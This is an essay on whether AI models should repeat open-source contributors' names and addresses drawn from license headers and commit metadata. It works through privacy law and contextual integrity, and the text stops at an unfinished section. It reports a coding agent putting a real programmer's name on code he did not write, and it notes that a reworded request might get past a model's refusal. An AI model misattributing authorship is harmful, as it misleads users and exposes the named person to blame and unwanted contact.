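# Should AI models repeat the names and contact details of open-source authors?

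## Author details in public code and how models come to repeat them

Open-source software has source code that anyone may read, copy and change under the terms of a license. Its authors usually publish it on a hosting site such as GitHub, in a repository, which is a folder of files together with the history of every change to them. The files and the history contain the names and email addresses of the people who wrote the code. AI developers train language models on these repositories, and the models can later repeat a contributor's name or address in an answer to a stranger. The contributors published these details themselves, and many of them want credit for their work or reports of bugs. But spammers can use the addresses too, and a contributor's name gives false credit if it is repeated in a file that person didn't write.

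In *StarCoder*, Li, Ben Allal and colleagues (2023) describe training a code-writing model of the same name on source files in more than 80 programming languages, GitHub issues (public discussion threads about bugs and requests) and commits (the saved changes that make up a repository's history). All three kinds of text contain personal details, so the team ran software to find and redact them before training.

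### Where the names sit

The most visible place is the license header, the comment at the top of a source file that states the copyright holder and the license. Here is one by an invented author, Ada Example:

```
/*
 * ringbuf.c - a fixed-size ring buffer
 * Copyright (c) 2019 Ada Example <ada@example.org>
 * SPDX-License-Identifier: MIT
 */
```

Many licenses require anyone who copies the code to keep this notice. Projects often put the same header on every file, so one address can occur hundreds of times in a repository. Many projects also keep a file named AUTHORS or CREDITS, which lists contributors and often their addresses. Git, the version-control program most open-source projects use, can use a file named .mailmap to map the names and addresses in old commits to a person's preferred ones, so this file can contain both old and new addresses for the same person.

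Git stores a name, an address and a date with every commit. This is the commit metadata. The Git manual gives the layout, and a commit by Ada would look like this (with shortened hashes):

```
tree 9c1f04e7...
parent 52ab7d30...
author Ada Example <ada@example.org> 1718000000 +0200
committer Ada Example <ada@example.org> 1718000000 +0200

Fix off-by-one error when the buffer is full

Signed-off-by: Ada Example <ada@example.org>
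```

The "tree" line identifies the state of all the files, and the "parent" line identifies the previous commit. The long number is the time in seconds since the start of 1970, here the morning of June 10, 2024. The "+0200" is Ada's offset from universal time, which gives a rough idea of where she was.

The last line is a sign-off, in which a named person certifies the right to contribute the change. The Linux kernel documentation's *Submitting patches* requires one on every patch, from "a known identity", and rules out anonymous contributions. Whoever signs off agrees to the Developer's Certificate of Origin. In its final clause, the contributor accepts that the project will keep a record of the contribution indefinitely and may redistribute it, "including all personal information I submit with it, including my sign-off". Few other places in a repository record such explicit agreement to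 publication, but the clause refers to redistribution "consistent with this project or the open source license(s) involved", which does not obviously include a chatbot's answer.

Commit messages also name people who wrote none of the code. Kernel developers add "Reported-by" for whoever found a bug, "Tested-by" for whoever tried the fix and "Reviewed-by" for whoever checked it. According to the Linux kernel documentation, they should ask permission before naming someone who reported a bug in private, but they can add a "Cc" line naming a person who had the chance to comment, even if that person did nothing. In issue threads, which are less formal, people sign their comments, mention one another by username and paste in error logs that may contain a colleague's address.

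### Why a published commit is hard to change

Ada can edit her license header at any time, although the earlier version of the file stays in the history. Her commit metadata is much harder to alter. Git names each commit by a hash, a 40-character checksum that it computes from the commit's contents plus a short prefix giving their type and length. The contents include the author line and the parent's hash. If c(n) stands for everything in the nth commit apart from the parent line, and H for the hash function, then

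h(n) = H(c(n), h(n−1)).

Suppose the project has 5,000 commits in a single sequence and Ada wants to change the address in commit 200. The change gives commit 200 a new hash. Commit 201 records the old hash as its parent, so it has to be updated and gets a new hash too, and the same happens to every later commit. Ada has to replace 4,801 commits to correct one address.

Git has tools that do this in minutes, but they don't change other people's copies. GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* explains that the old commits survive in clones (other people's full copies), forks (copies that others develop separately on the site) and cached pages. A colleague who updates an old clone and then uploads from it can bring the address back. Rewriting also invalidates digital signatures on the affected commits, and it can draw attention to what it removes, because anyone with an older clone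 can compare the two histories. A training set collected before the rewrite is another old copy, and Ada can't edit it.

### No-reply addresses

Keeping an address out of the history is far easier than removing it later. In *Private emails, now more private* (2017), GitHub reminded users that pushing (uploading) commits to a public repository also publishes their authorship metadata. Users can instead commit with a GitHub no-reply address, which links commits to an account without revealing a mailbox. According to GitHub's *Email addresses reference*, accounts created after July 18, 2017 get one in the form ID+USERNAME@users.noreply.github.com. Some older accounts have a form without the ID number, and those accounts lose their link to past commits if the user changes username.

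The protection has gaps. Once a user turns on email privacy, GitHub uses the no-reply address for edits made on the website, but users have to set it in Git themselves for commits made on their own computers. GitHub's *Setting your commit email address* adds that earlier commits keep the earlier address. An optional setting blocks uploads that would expose a private address. According to GitHub's *Blocking command line pushes that expose your personal email address*, however, the check covers only the most recent commit in a push, so a private address in an older commit could still get through. A no-reply address also contains the username, and the name field next to it may hold the contributor's full name.

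Organizations disagree about whether contributors should hide their email addresses. The US Department of Veterans Affairs' *Public email configuration* shows staff how to use no-reply addresses to keep their work addresses out of commits. Developers of Gentoo, a Linux distribution, have had doubts about such addresses. In the thread *Reconsidering github "noreply" emails in author/signed-off-by*, which includes a reply by Niilola (2023), Sam James argued that a no-reply address is on its face unsuitable for authorship lines and sign-offs because nobody can use it to contact the person.

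### A name in a commit does not prove authorship

Git takes the name and email address from two settings on the user's computer and checks neither, so Ada could enter anybody's. *Attributing Open-Source Contributions is Critical but Difficult*, a study by Holtgrave, Friedrich and colleagues presented at the NDSS security symposium in February 2025, examines the consequences. A commit can involve three people: the author, who wrote the change; the committer, who recorded it; and the pusher, who uploaded it. Only the pusher has to log in, and they can enter any name and address for the author and committer.

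To demonstrate this, the researchers uploaded a commit to GitHub in the name of Dependabot, GitHub's own bot for updating a project's dependencies. GitHub displayed it just like a genuine one. GitHub does not notify users when someone else uploads a commit under their email address.

They then measured how exposed real projects are, starting from 50,328 repositories on which other software depends. GitHub releases data on pushers only for recent activity, so this part of the study covers 7,546 of them between April and July 2024. In 6,479 of those (85.9%), at least one upload contained a commit whose author or committer was not the account that pushed it. This figure is an upper bound on the opportunity for forgery, not a count of forgeries. Most of these mismatches are probably innocent, since reviewers, bots and mirror sites all upload other people's work. GitHub trusts the address in the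 commit for the same reason, saying that crediting everything to the pusher would be wrong more often.

A digital signature can tie a commit to the holder of a private key, but Holtgrave and colleagues found that 95.4% of committers had never signed one. Even a valid signature authenticates the committer, who may not be the author.

The study also found that 4,107 of the 138,743 internet domains in the commit addresses (about 3%) no longer had an owner. Whoever registers such a domain receives the mail sent to it, so a model that accurately repeats an address from a 2012 commit could send a confidential bug report to a stranger.

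### How a name reaches a model's output

A model may have memorized the name. Salerno, Al-Kaswan and Izadi (2025), in *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?*, use a definition of memorization from earlier work by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues. If a string s follows a passage p of k tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, s is extractable with k tokens of context when the model, given p, produces exactly s by picking the most likely token at every step. If p is Ada's header up to and including "Copyright (c) 2019 Ada" and the model continues with "Example <ada@example.org>", it has memorized her address by this definition.

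License text is easy for models to memorize. Salerno and colleagues tested StarCoder2, a successor to StarCoder, on Java passages that occurred more than three times in its training data. The smallest version, with 3 billion parameters, reproduced 85 of 124 license passages (69%), compared with 115 of 388 passages of ordinary program logic (30%). The researchers noticed many names and email addresses among the memorized passages of all kinds. They did not count them, so the 69% rate applies only to license text.

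Repetition explains much of why models reproduce this text. When the researchers trained the same model further on 20,000 new Java files, it could reproduce about 5% of the passages that occurred once in those files, 24% of those that occurred twice and 45% of those that occurred three times. A header that appears in every file of a project is repeated many times. After the further training, the model reproduced only 8 of the original 124 license passages, but it also reproduced 185 of 284 license passages from the new files. Fine-tuning may therefore replace memorized headers with new ones more than it removes them.

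A model can also invent a name or address. Headers follow a rigid pattern, and a model that has learned the pattern can fill it in with plausible details that were never in the training data, such as a common first name joined to a company's domain. These details may happen to belong to a real person. A reader usually cannot tell from the output alone whether the model invented a detail or memorized it. Someone with access to the training data can search it to check, and Li and colleagues released a tool for doing this with StarCoder. But most companies do not publish their training data.

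Models sometimes credit code to a real person who did not write it, though such misattribution can be hard to establish. In 2025 a developer used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to write a large addition to the compiler for the programming language OCaml. BestHub's *Why OCaml Maintainers Rejected a 13,000‑Line AI‑Generated Pull Request* recounts that the generated files listed a real programmer at Jane Street Europe as an author. That programmer contributes to OxCaml, a related project that was building the same feature, and another OCaml contributor pointed out that many of the files seemed to copy OxCaml's work. Stein (2025) quotes the submitter's explanation: "AI decided to do so and I didn't question it." The credit was wrong if the code was new, but it may have been accurate if the code was copied.

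Finally, the model may copy a name or address from text it reads while working. A coding agent opens files, reads commit logs and searches the web, and any contact details it finds can end up in its answer. Redacting the training data does not prevent this, because the model is not recalling the details from training. Copied details are also as current as their source, while memorized ones may be out of date.

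### Four test cases

Whether repeating a name is harmless, required or wrong depends a good deal on what the user asked for and what the model was doing. Most situations fall into one of four cases.

- *Contact request.* A user has found a bug in Ada's ring-buffer library and asks how to report it to the maintainer, the person who looks after the project. The model could give Ada's address, or point to the project's issue tracker or its published instructions for reporting bugs.
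- *Copied code.* A user asks for a ring buffer, and the model reproduces a function that Ada wrote and licensed. It can print her copyright notice along with the function or leave it out.
- *New file.* The model writes a file of its own and puts Ada's name and address in the header, although she had nothing to do with it.
- *Person look-up.* A user gives the name "Ada Example" and asks for that person's email address, without mentioning any software or any reason for wanting it.

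## The view that published details are free to repeat

On this view, a model does an open-source author no wrong by repeating a contact address that the author published. People often put an address in a license header so that strangers can write to them about bugs or permissions. Anyone can read it there, and a web search will often find it. A model that gives out the address reveals no secret and saves the person asking a minute's work, much as a search engine would.

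The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum (1998), in *Protecting Privacy in an Information Age*, calls this reasoning the "knock-down" argument because so many philosophers, judges and businesses had found it decisive, though she rejects it. By this argument, someone who walks through town in a red sweater has made no effort to hide it, so they can't reasonably expect to take the information back. Stopping other people from noticing or mentioning the sweater would restrict their freedom, and the wearer has little reason to object to so trivial a fact being shared. Nissenbaum finds the same reasoning in *California v. Greenwood* (1988), where the US Supreme Court held that people had no reasonable expectation of privacy in garbage they had left out for collection. Ada's case looks easier than either of these, because maintainers publish their addresses so that strangers can contact them.

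### What contributors accept when they sign off

The document that best supports this view is the Developer Certificate of Origin, which contributors accept by adding a sign-off. According to the Linux Foundation's *Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO)*, virtually all the projects the foundation hosts use it. The Linux kernel's maintainers introduced it in the early 2000s, after the company SCO Group claimed in court that Linux contained its code without permission. They wanted a documented chain of who had submitted which patch.

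In clauses (a) to (c), the contributor certifies that they wrote the code, based it on suitably licensed work, or are passing it on from someone who certified the same. Under clause (d), which was added later, they also agree, each time they sign off a patch, to the indefinite storage and redistribution of their personal information. The Linux Foundation considers the clause helpful in establishing what contributors can reasonably expect, especially in light of the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law.

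Some projects add their own notices. CHAOSS is a Linux Foundation project that develops metrics for the health of open-source communities. In its data policy, CHAOSS (2021) tells contributors that it will not remove, anonymize or redact personal details in its public history, so that the record stays authentic. It releases its documented communications under the MIT License, which lets anyone copy and reuse them. It tells contributors who have legal rights over their data that they supplied it on the understanding that it would be public and archived for the long term.

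CHAOSS has different rules for details that people gave for other purposes. For example, it restricts access to conference registrations and deletes them within two months after it stops needing them. The policy also names a contact for requests "to be anonymized or removed from our data". This appears to conflict with the refusal to redact, unless such requests apply only to data outside the public history.

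### Public information in US privacy law

The California Consumer Privacy Act gives the state's residents rights over personal information that larger businesses hold, including a right to have it deleted. According to a digest from the California Legislature, the act does not count "publicly available" information as personal information. That category includes government records, material from widely distributed media, and anything a business has a reasonable basis to believe the person lawfully made available to the general public.

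TrueVault's *What Is Publicly Available Information Under the CCPA?* explains that a later law significantly broadened the exclusion from January 2023. The exclusion now also covers information that a person told someone who then passed it on, unless the person restricted it to a specific audience. It may therefore cover a bug reporter's name that a developer puts in a commit message. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar exclusion in Oregon's privacy act.

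Ada's license header fits the California wording well. If the exclusion applies, her address is not personal information under the act, so she can't use the act to make an AI company delete it.

The exclusion has limits. A business needs a reasonable basis for its belief, and Hong and colleagues argue that a company scraping the web indiscriminately has none, because its software cannot determine who posted each item or for what audience. A company that collects only public, openly licensed repositories is in a better position, but it will still pick up some addresses that someone's colleague pasted into an error log. Hong and colleagues also suggest that information can lose its public status when a business uses it for a purpose other than the one for which it was published. This is doubtful, because the act's original text had such a condition for government records, and the California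 Legislature deleted it through *CA AB874*, a bill passed in 2019.

California has also considered a much stricter rule. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1008 (Bauer-Kahan)*, a draft of that bill would have denied "publicly available" status to anything gathered from websites by automated mass extraction, which is how developers get much of their training data. The governor signed a version of the bill in September 2024. *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?*, by Francis, Do and Gray, explains that the law provides that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems that can output it. EPIC's *California Legislative Session Roundup* describes the law the same way and gives its effective date as January 1, 2025.

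Industry groups had asked for a veto in a letter published by the trade association CCIA (2024). They called it inaccurate and misleading to treat an AI system as a format of personal information, and complained that the bill did not define "AI systems". The change may make no difference for Ada, because if her address is publicly available information, it isn't personal information in any format.

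These statutes define which data a regulator can act on. A legislature may exclude public information because policing it would cost too much or restrict speech, so the exclusion is only weak evidence that repeating an address does no harm.

### How much contributors chose

Typing an address into a license header is deliberate, but Git attaches the configured address to every commit, and a beginner may upload dozens of commits before noticing. Someone whom a developer names in a "Cc" line may not have chosen to publish their address.

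The sign-off is the most explicit form of agreement, but it is also a condition of contributing. The Linux Foundation notes that automated checks can block a contribution without one. A hobbyist can take their patch elsewhere, while someone employed to work on the kernel is less free to refuse. Defenders can fairly answer that people often accept conditions knowingly, and that a project has good reason to know who wrote its code. Those points justify the project's own use of the record, but they do less to justify unrelated uses.

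The agreement's scope is also unclear, because clause (d) allows redistribution only if it is "consistent with" the project or its license. On a broad reading, an open-source license lets anyone copy the repository for any purpose, so a company may include the whole history in a training set, and a model may repeat parts of it. The clause can also be read more narrowly, as covering only "a record of the contribution", meaning something that connects a person to a change in the code.

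The copied-code case fits both readings, since the notice stays with the function it describes. The contact request fits the narrow reading less well, but giving the address at least serves the project. In the person look-up, the model gives an address without any code, project or license, and it is hard to say what such an answer would be consistent with.

The Linux Foundation describes the certificate as a one-way statement by the contributor, not a contract or a license. An AI company can therefore cite it as evidence of what Ada expected, but not as permission she gave the company.

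The people who drafted these texts also didn't have chatbots in mind. The certificate's copyright notice is dated 2004 and 2006. The CHAOSS policy, last updated in August 2021, lists uses that contributors should expect, such as contributor lists, publications and social media posts, but does not mention training models. Defenders reply that open licenses exist to permit uses nobody foresaw, and that an author who chooses the MIT License can't object when the code ends up in a product they dislike. This is right about the code, but the license grants rights in a copyrighted work, so it does not cover an email address.

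### Privacy in public

Nissenbaum objects more generally that the knock-down argument is vague about what people have consented to. Shoppers accept that others in the supermarket will see what is in their carts. They have not agreed to let a company record the contents, sell the list and combine it with other lists to predict their behavior. Someone buying a pregnancy test in a drugstore has to let people nearby see it, but has not agreed to its publication. Nissenbaum distinguishes between exposing something to observation and giving up control over it. She points out that copyright and patents already let people show their work to everyone and still limit what others do with it. Open-source licensing is a good example, because Ada's header publishes her code and sets conditions on its use.

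Nissenbaum identifies two practices that can wrong people even when every fact is public. One is moving information from the setting where people gave it to one where it does not belong. She mentions an actress whose murderer traced her through driver records, a case that helped lead Congress to restrict the sale of those records. The other is aggregation, or combining scattered facts into a profile. In 1990 the software company Lotus and the credit bureau Equifax announced a database of about 120 million Americans, with names, addresses, estimated incomes and buying habits. The companies insisted it violated nobody's privacy, but canceled it after an estimated 30,000 letters of protest.

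Aggregation is a serious worry for only some model outputs. A license header already pairs Ada's name with her address, so a model that repeats it isn't aggregating anything. But ten years of her commits could show where she worked, what hours she kept and when she changed time zones. A model that assembled all this when someone looked her up would reveal far more than any one file does.

Nissenbaum also observes that inconvenience used to protect people. Court records were always public, but anyone who wanted one had to travel to the courthouse and copy it out. The defenders of free repetition have the stronger argument on this point, because public code was easy to search long before chatbots, and Ada's address was already fairly easy to find.

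Michael Zimmer's *But the data is already public* (2010) examines a case in which researchers relied on the argument that their data was already public. In 2006 a team from Harvard and the University of California, Los Angeles, began collecting the Facebook profiles of a class of 1,640 students at an unnamed college. They removed the names and released the first batch of data in September 2008. Within days, Zimmer worked out that the college was Harvard, using only the public guide to the dataset and the researchers' remarks. The guide showed that several states and nationalities had only one student each, so individuals would have been easy to pick out. The team withdrew the data.

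The lead researcher, Jason Kaufman, defended the release by saying the team had not used anything "not otherwise available on Facebook", and compared the work to taking notes on people in a public square. Zimmer replies that an observer in a square sees whoever happens to pass and learns little about them, while the team systematically copied a whole class's politics, friendships and sexual interests. The research assistants who collected the profiles also appear to have belonged to the college's own Facebook network, so they could have seen pages that students had closed to outsiders. The information available to them on Facebook was therefore not necessarily available to everyone.

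This last criticism doesn't apply to public repositories, which anyone can read. Zimmer's complaints about secondary use and errors apply better. The students had posted their details for friends and had no chance to correct the researchers' data. Ada can't correct a training set either, and commit data can contain forged names and outdated addresses.

### What "already public" includes

Hong and colleagues audited DataComp CommonPool, a dataset of 12.8 billion captioned images that its curators drew from snapshots of public web pages from 2014 to 2022. In April 2025 they downloaded a random 0.1% of it, or 12.8 million samples. They used software to flag possible personal details in the captions and in text inside the images, then manually checked the flagged items they counted.

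The clearest result was for résumés and cover letters. A keyword search found 3,770 candidate images, of which 3,634 could still be downloaded. The team discarded fakes and illegible images, which left 805. They then searched for each person online and counted a match only if at least three details agreed, such as job title, city and graduation year. They matched 168 documents, which implies between 136,000 and 200,000 in the full dataset, at 95% confidence. Of the 168, 112 included a physical address, and 11 of those explicitly included a home address.

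Many of these people may have published the documents themselves to find work, but twenty of the résumés appeared on more than one image-hosting site. In another case, the team traced a document showing a Social Security number to a social media account in the person's name. CommonPool's copy came from a different site, so deleting the original post would not have removed it. By April 2025, 21.4% of the image links in the sample had stopped working, about a fifth of them because the site refused access, but the captions remained in the dataset.

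The audit is evidence against the assumption that people's details are online because they want strangers to have them now. It is less direct evidence about code, because the team studied images and captions. They also examined the training data rather than what models repeated. Their software flagged about 16,000 possible email addresses in the sample's captions, but many of its detections were false alarms.

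Defenders can also say that a source file usually has a license inviting people to copy it, unlike a résumé on an image-hosting site. Hong and colleagues propose a draft statute that would partly recognize this difference by counting "publicly licensed publications" as public. But it would withdraw that status from mass-scraped data unless the person knowingly intended unrestricted reuse, and the two sides dispute whether Ada intended that for her address.

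### Whether a model adds anything to a search engine

Defenders can accept much of this and still question how much difference the model makes. If Ada's address is one search away, withholding it protects her very little and inconveniences the person with a bug to report. A model that searches the web while it works is closely comparable to a search engine, since it finds the same page and can link to it.

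A search result leads to the file, where the reader can see which project Ada's address belongs to and whether she has replaced it. A model answering from memory usually gives the address without a source or a date. If she changes the header, search engines will eventually pick up the new version, but the model will keep the old one until its developer trains a replacement. Defenders can point out that clones and forks keep old addresses too, but someone who reads an old clone can at least see that it is old.

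The argument from publication also holds only if the details were published. When a model invents a plausible address that happens to belong to a stranger, the stranger may never have put it online. In the new-file case, Ada published her name and address but never claimed to have written the file.

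## The view that the context decides

Nissenbaum developed her criticism of the "already public" argument into a theory, contextual integrity, which defines privacy as the flow of information in keeping with the norms of its social context. For example, a doctor may share a patient's symptom with a specialist but not with the patient's boss, and this depends little on whether the symptom is a secret. If the theory is right, Ada's decision to publish her address doesn't settle what a model may do with it. The answer can differ between the contact request and the person look-up.

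In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum (2004) used the theory to explain what is wrong with surveillance in public, such as by closed-circuit television or supermarket shopper cards. She drew on the political philosopher Michael Walzer, who argued that different spheres of social life have different rules for distributing goods. She argued that each context likewise has norms about which information people may gather there and how they may pass it on.

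### Stating a norm and finding a breach

Nissenbaum's book *Privacy in Context* (2009) gives these norms a standard form. Internet2, a consortium of American universities and research networks, has published long extracts from it. A complete norm has five parameters, which the patient's visit to the doctor illustrates:

- The *sender* passes the information on (the patient).
- The *recipient* gets it (the doctor).
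- The *subject* is the person it concerns (the patient again).
- The *information type* is the kind of fact (a symptom).
- The *transmission principle* is the condition on the flow (in confidence).

Sender, recipient and subject are roles. It matters that the recipient is a doctor, because doctors have training and duties that a passer-by lacks.

The transmission principle is the least familiar parameter. The book mentions consent, need, entitlement, reciprocity, compulsion and sale as examples. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) contrasts this with "notice and choice", under which a company respects privacy as long as it informs people and lets them refuse. She sees no loss of privacy when the US tax authority requires people to report their earnings, whether they agree or not, because the flow is appropriate.

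To find a breach, an analyst lists all five values for the established practice and the new one, then compares them. Nissenbaum uses this method to argue against people who say that nothing changes when courts put their paper records online. She also applies it to video cameras in public places. Anyone on the street could already see the people there, but those people could see who was looking at them. With a camera they can't, so the transmission principle changes.

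According to the book, a change in the actors, the information type or the transmission principle is a prima facie violation, meaning the new practice is wrong unless someone can justify it. To decide whether it is justified, the analyst considers who gains and who loses, then the effect on moral and political values such as fairness and autonomy, and finally whether the new flow serves the purposes of the context. For example, doctors who report certain diseases to health officials depart from strict confidentiality, but Nissenbaum accepts this because it serves the aims of health care.

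### What open-source developers expect

A license header and a commit log both contain Ada's name and address, but people use them for different things. The usual flows look roughly like this:

| Parameter | License header | Commit log |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Ada as licensor, then anyone who passes the file on | Ada as contributor, then the project that publishes the history |
| Recipient | People who receive a copy of the code | Maintainers, reviewers and other developers (in practice, anyone who copies the history) |
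| Subject | Ada as copyright holder | Ada as author, plus any reporters, testers and reviewers |
| Information type | Name, year, license and often an address, all about one file | Name, address, time and time zone, all about one change |
| Transmission principle | The notice stays with the code, and the address is for questions about it | The record is public and permanent, and the address is for questions about the change |

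Some of these expectations are written down. According to the Linux kernel documentation, a "Tested-by" line credits the tester and helps maintainers find testers for later patches. The chain of sign-offs should show the real route a patch took into the kernel. People who put their names in a kernel commit can therefore expect other developers to see their names and sometimes write to them.

Thorsten Leemhuis later added a section to the kernel's documentation headed "Tagging people requires permission". Most tags need explicit permission from the person named. For "Cc", "Reported-by" and "Suggested-by" lines, implicit permission is enough if the person has already contributed to the kernel under that name and address. For the last two, the person must also have made the report or suggestion in public. The kernel's bug tracker counts as public, but the email addresses people use there are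 private. Under the Linux kernel's *[PATCH v4] docs*, developers should not expose those addresses in tags unless the person has used them in earlier contributions.

This rule fits contextual integrity well. A bug report can be public while its author's address is not, and an address from an old commit can go into a new one because both are the same kind of record. An earlier draft, the Linux kernel's *[PATCH v2 2/2] docs*, noted that most bug trackers show addresses only to logged-in users.

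GitHub's Acceptable Use Policies also forbid people to use information from the site to send unsolicited emails or to sell personal information, for instance to recruiters and job boards. This applies whether they scraped the information or got it through GitHub's API. Anyone who collects personal information may use it only for the purpose the user authorized, and must respond promptly to removal requests and "do not contact" requests. The policies expressly allow archivists to use public information for archiving, and researchers to use public, non-personal information for open-access research. They do not mention training AI models, and it is hard to say what purpose Ada authorized when she typed her address into a header. They are also one company's terms of use, so they don't cover training data from another host.

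### The 2016 list of commit addresses

Developers' reactions are also evidence of norms. *Large-Scale-Exploit of GitHub Repository Metadata and Preventive Measures* (2019) reports that in 2016 somebody published a list of more than five million email addresses from GitHub commits. Users complained to GitHub, even though the addresses came from GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity. According to the notes in the list's repository, *all github commit emails*, GitHub asked on June 3 for the list to be removed. The compiler took it down in good faith, although GH Archive's data was still available. GH Archive then agreed to partly scramble the addresses in its data.

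A few months earlier, GHTorrent, a copy of GitHub's activity data for researchers, had removed users' addresses from its downloads. *Worse Than Spam* (2017) describes a heated debate before the removal, in which some users raised legal and privacy concerns.

In both episodes the addresses were already public, and people objected when someone collected them in bulk and separated them from the code. Their objection is hard to explain if anyone may repeat published details. Contextual integrity explains it, although a dislike of spam would explain much of it too.

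People also break these norms. *Tell HN*, a discussion on the forum Hacker News, is about startups that scrape GitHub activity and email the users they find. One participant had reported to GitHub more than five times and believed it had never acted. Another asked how anyone outside the company would know whether GitHub had banned the account responsible. The complaints suggest that the norm exists, but Ada can't rely on GitHub to enforce it.

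### The four cases, parameter by parameter

The next table compares each case with the established flow it most resembles. The comparison for the copied-code case applies if the model prints the notice.

| Parameter | Contact request | Copied code | New file | Person look-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Changed | Changed | Changed | Changed |
| Recipient | Same: a user of the code | Same: someone who receives the code | Same: readers of the file | Changed: anyone at all |
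| Subject | Same: Ada as maintainer | Same: Ada as copyright holder | Changed: Ada as author of code she didn't write | Changed: Ada as a private individual |
| Information type | Same: a contact for the project | Same: a copyright notice | Changed: a false claim of authorship | Changed: a contact for a person |
| Transmission principle | Same: for a question about the code | Same: the notice stays with the code | Changed: her name goes on other people's code without permission | Changed: anyone who asks gets it |

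The contact request and the person look-up can produce the same output, and they differ mainly in what the person asking wants it for. None of the five parameters covers that purpose directly. Nissenbaum reports that the computer scientist Anupam Datta urged her to add a sixth parameter for use, and that she was increasingly persuaded. GitHub's ban on spam already restricts what people do with an address after they have it.

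This view has no parameter for truth either, which matters for the new file. The false header still counts as a breach, because a notice belongs on code that the person wrote. If the model put "Reviewed-by: Ada Example" in a kernel commit without asking her, it would also break the written rule on tags, even if her address is public.

If the model copies Ada's function and leaves out her notice, it discloses none of her details. Norms can require a flow of information as well as forbid one, so the theory can count the omission as a breach. But it would be odd to call the omission an invasion of her privacy, and her complaint would be about credit.

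### Whether the changes are justified

The sender changes in every case, so all four are prima facie violations. Search engines would have failed the same test when they were new. Whether a case is acceptable depends mostly on the second stage, not on how many parameters changed.

The contact request is easy to justify. The user gets help, other users get a better library, and Ada learns about a fault in her code. The answer also serves maintenance, which is one of the purposes of open-source collaboration. The problem is the number of messages. GHTorrent warns researchers that developers who would ordinarily help with a survey can become hostile when they receive too many requests. A model with millions of users could send Ada more mail than she can handle, even if each message is reasonable. If her project has an issue tracker or instructions for reporting bugs, it is better for the model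 to direct the user there, since the user gets the same help and Ada keeps some control over her inbox.

Printing the notice with copied code is even easier to justify. The user learns the license terms and whom to ask about them, and Ada gets credit. Open-source licensing depends on people passing on these notices, so the model is doing what any redistributor should.

Nobody gains from the false header in the new file. The user has a file that lists the wrong owner, and Ada may get questions or blame for code she has never seen. Anyone who later traces a bug or checks the rights to the code will start with the wrong person. This case fails all three parts of the evaluation, and would fail even if Ada didn't mind strangers having her address.

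The person look-up is harder. Some people who ask will be old colleagues with a good reason, and others will be recruiters or people with a grudge. The model usually can't tell them apart. Ada has an interest in deciding who can reach her, and in contributing to a public project without becoming reachable for every other purpose.

Another argument appeals to the purposes of the context. Nissenbaum points out that patients who fear that their records will reach the wrong people may lie to doctors or stay away, which harms public health as well as the patients. *Worse Than Spam* raises a similar possibility about developers, who may respond to unwanted mail by removing their addresses from their profiles. If they do, people with bugs to report can't reach them either. The paper does not measure how often developers remove their addresses for this reason.

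So the look-up has the weakest justification of the three cases in which Ada has the right to publish the address. How serious the wrong is depends on what else the model says. If the model gives only a single address that a web search would find in a minute, it probably does Ada little harm.

### From an address to a profile

The harm grows when the model combines the address with other facts. In a 2019 paper, Nissenbaum compares this to a food chain, in which analysts use simple data to derive more revealing data. In one of her examples, the department store Target analyzed customers' purchases to work out which of them were pregnant. Customers may accept that a store knows what they bought and still be shocked that it knows they are pregnant.

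A company in Target's position can argue that it obtained the purchase records legitimately and may draw any conclusion from them. Nissenbaum replies that being able to infer something doesn't make it right to use or pass on. An analyst has to judge the flow of the new information separately, with its own five parameters and effects. Sometimes the inference is a reason to restrict the original data too. For example, the United States tightened the rules on Social Security numbers after their role in identity fraud became clear.

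The same reasoning applies to a commit history. Developers accept timestamps because they need to know the order in which changes happened, but that doesn't mean they accept someone using those timestamps to build a profile of Ada's working life. Even if an AI company is allowed to keep a copy of her project, it needs a separate justification for a model that answers questions about her habits.

These summaries have become cheap to produce. *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) cites figures for AI research tools that gather scattered personal details, such as childhood addresses and the answers to security questions, for less than $1 per task. It puts their F1 score above 0.94 out of 1, which means that they found most of the true details and that most of what they reported was correct. The figures aren't specific to software developers, but they weaken the reply that a person's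 details are too scattered for anyone to bother collecting.

Nissenbaum admits that "data primitives", raw traces such as a mouse click or a sensor reading, are difficult for her theory. People have no expectations about these traces because the traces mean nothing to them until somebody interprets them. A time-zone offset in a commit is close to a data primitive, since few contributors think of it as a record of where they were. The numbers that make up a trained model pose a similar problem. Developers have no norms about those numbers, so the theory is much easier to apply to what a model outputs than to what it has stored.

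### How researchers have applied the theory to language models

Several teams have used contextual integrity to test whether language models handle personal information properly. In *Position: Contextual Integrity Is Inadequately Applied to Language Models*, Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025) argue that they have mostly tested something else. They take four tenets from Nissenbaum's 2019 paper:

1. Privacy is the appropriate flow of information.
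2. Appropriate flows conform to the norms of a context.
3. Describing a flow takes all five parameters.
4. The second-stage evaluation determines whether a norm, or a flow that breaches it, is legitimate.

They then checked nine works against these tenets. Seven described flows with all five parameters. Only one met the first tenet, because the others treated privacy as keeping sensitive data from leaking, sharing as little as possible, or complying with regulations. None met the second or fourth.

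The second tenet is the most relevant to public code. The nine works used statutes, general instructions such as "share minimal information", or the opinions of survey participants and annotators in place of norms. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu reply that complying with the law is different from respecting norms. Photographing a stranger on a train, for example, may be legal and still violate that person's privacy. Survey answers have a different weakness, since people may dislike a rule that serves everyone, such as doctors' duty to report certain diseases.

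Ada's address illustrates the gap between law and norms. It may not be personal information under California's privacy act, but that is weak evidence of whether developers accept its use in a person look-up. GitHub's policies are also weak evidence, because a company's lawyers can rewrite them. The kernel's rule on tags is better evidence, because it comes from people who work on the project, but it covers only one community.

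This is a demanding standard. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu suggest that agreeing on norms may take deliberation among academics, government and industry, which few research teams could organize before running an experiment. They also accept that the nine works remain useful, as long as their authors don't claim to have measured privacy in Nissenbaum's sense.

They also complain that none of the nine works controlled for the wording of questions or the order of options, either of which can change a language model's answers. A model that decides case by case whether to give out Ada's address could have the same weakness, so a user who gets a refusal might only need to reword the request.

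### Disagreement about the norms

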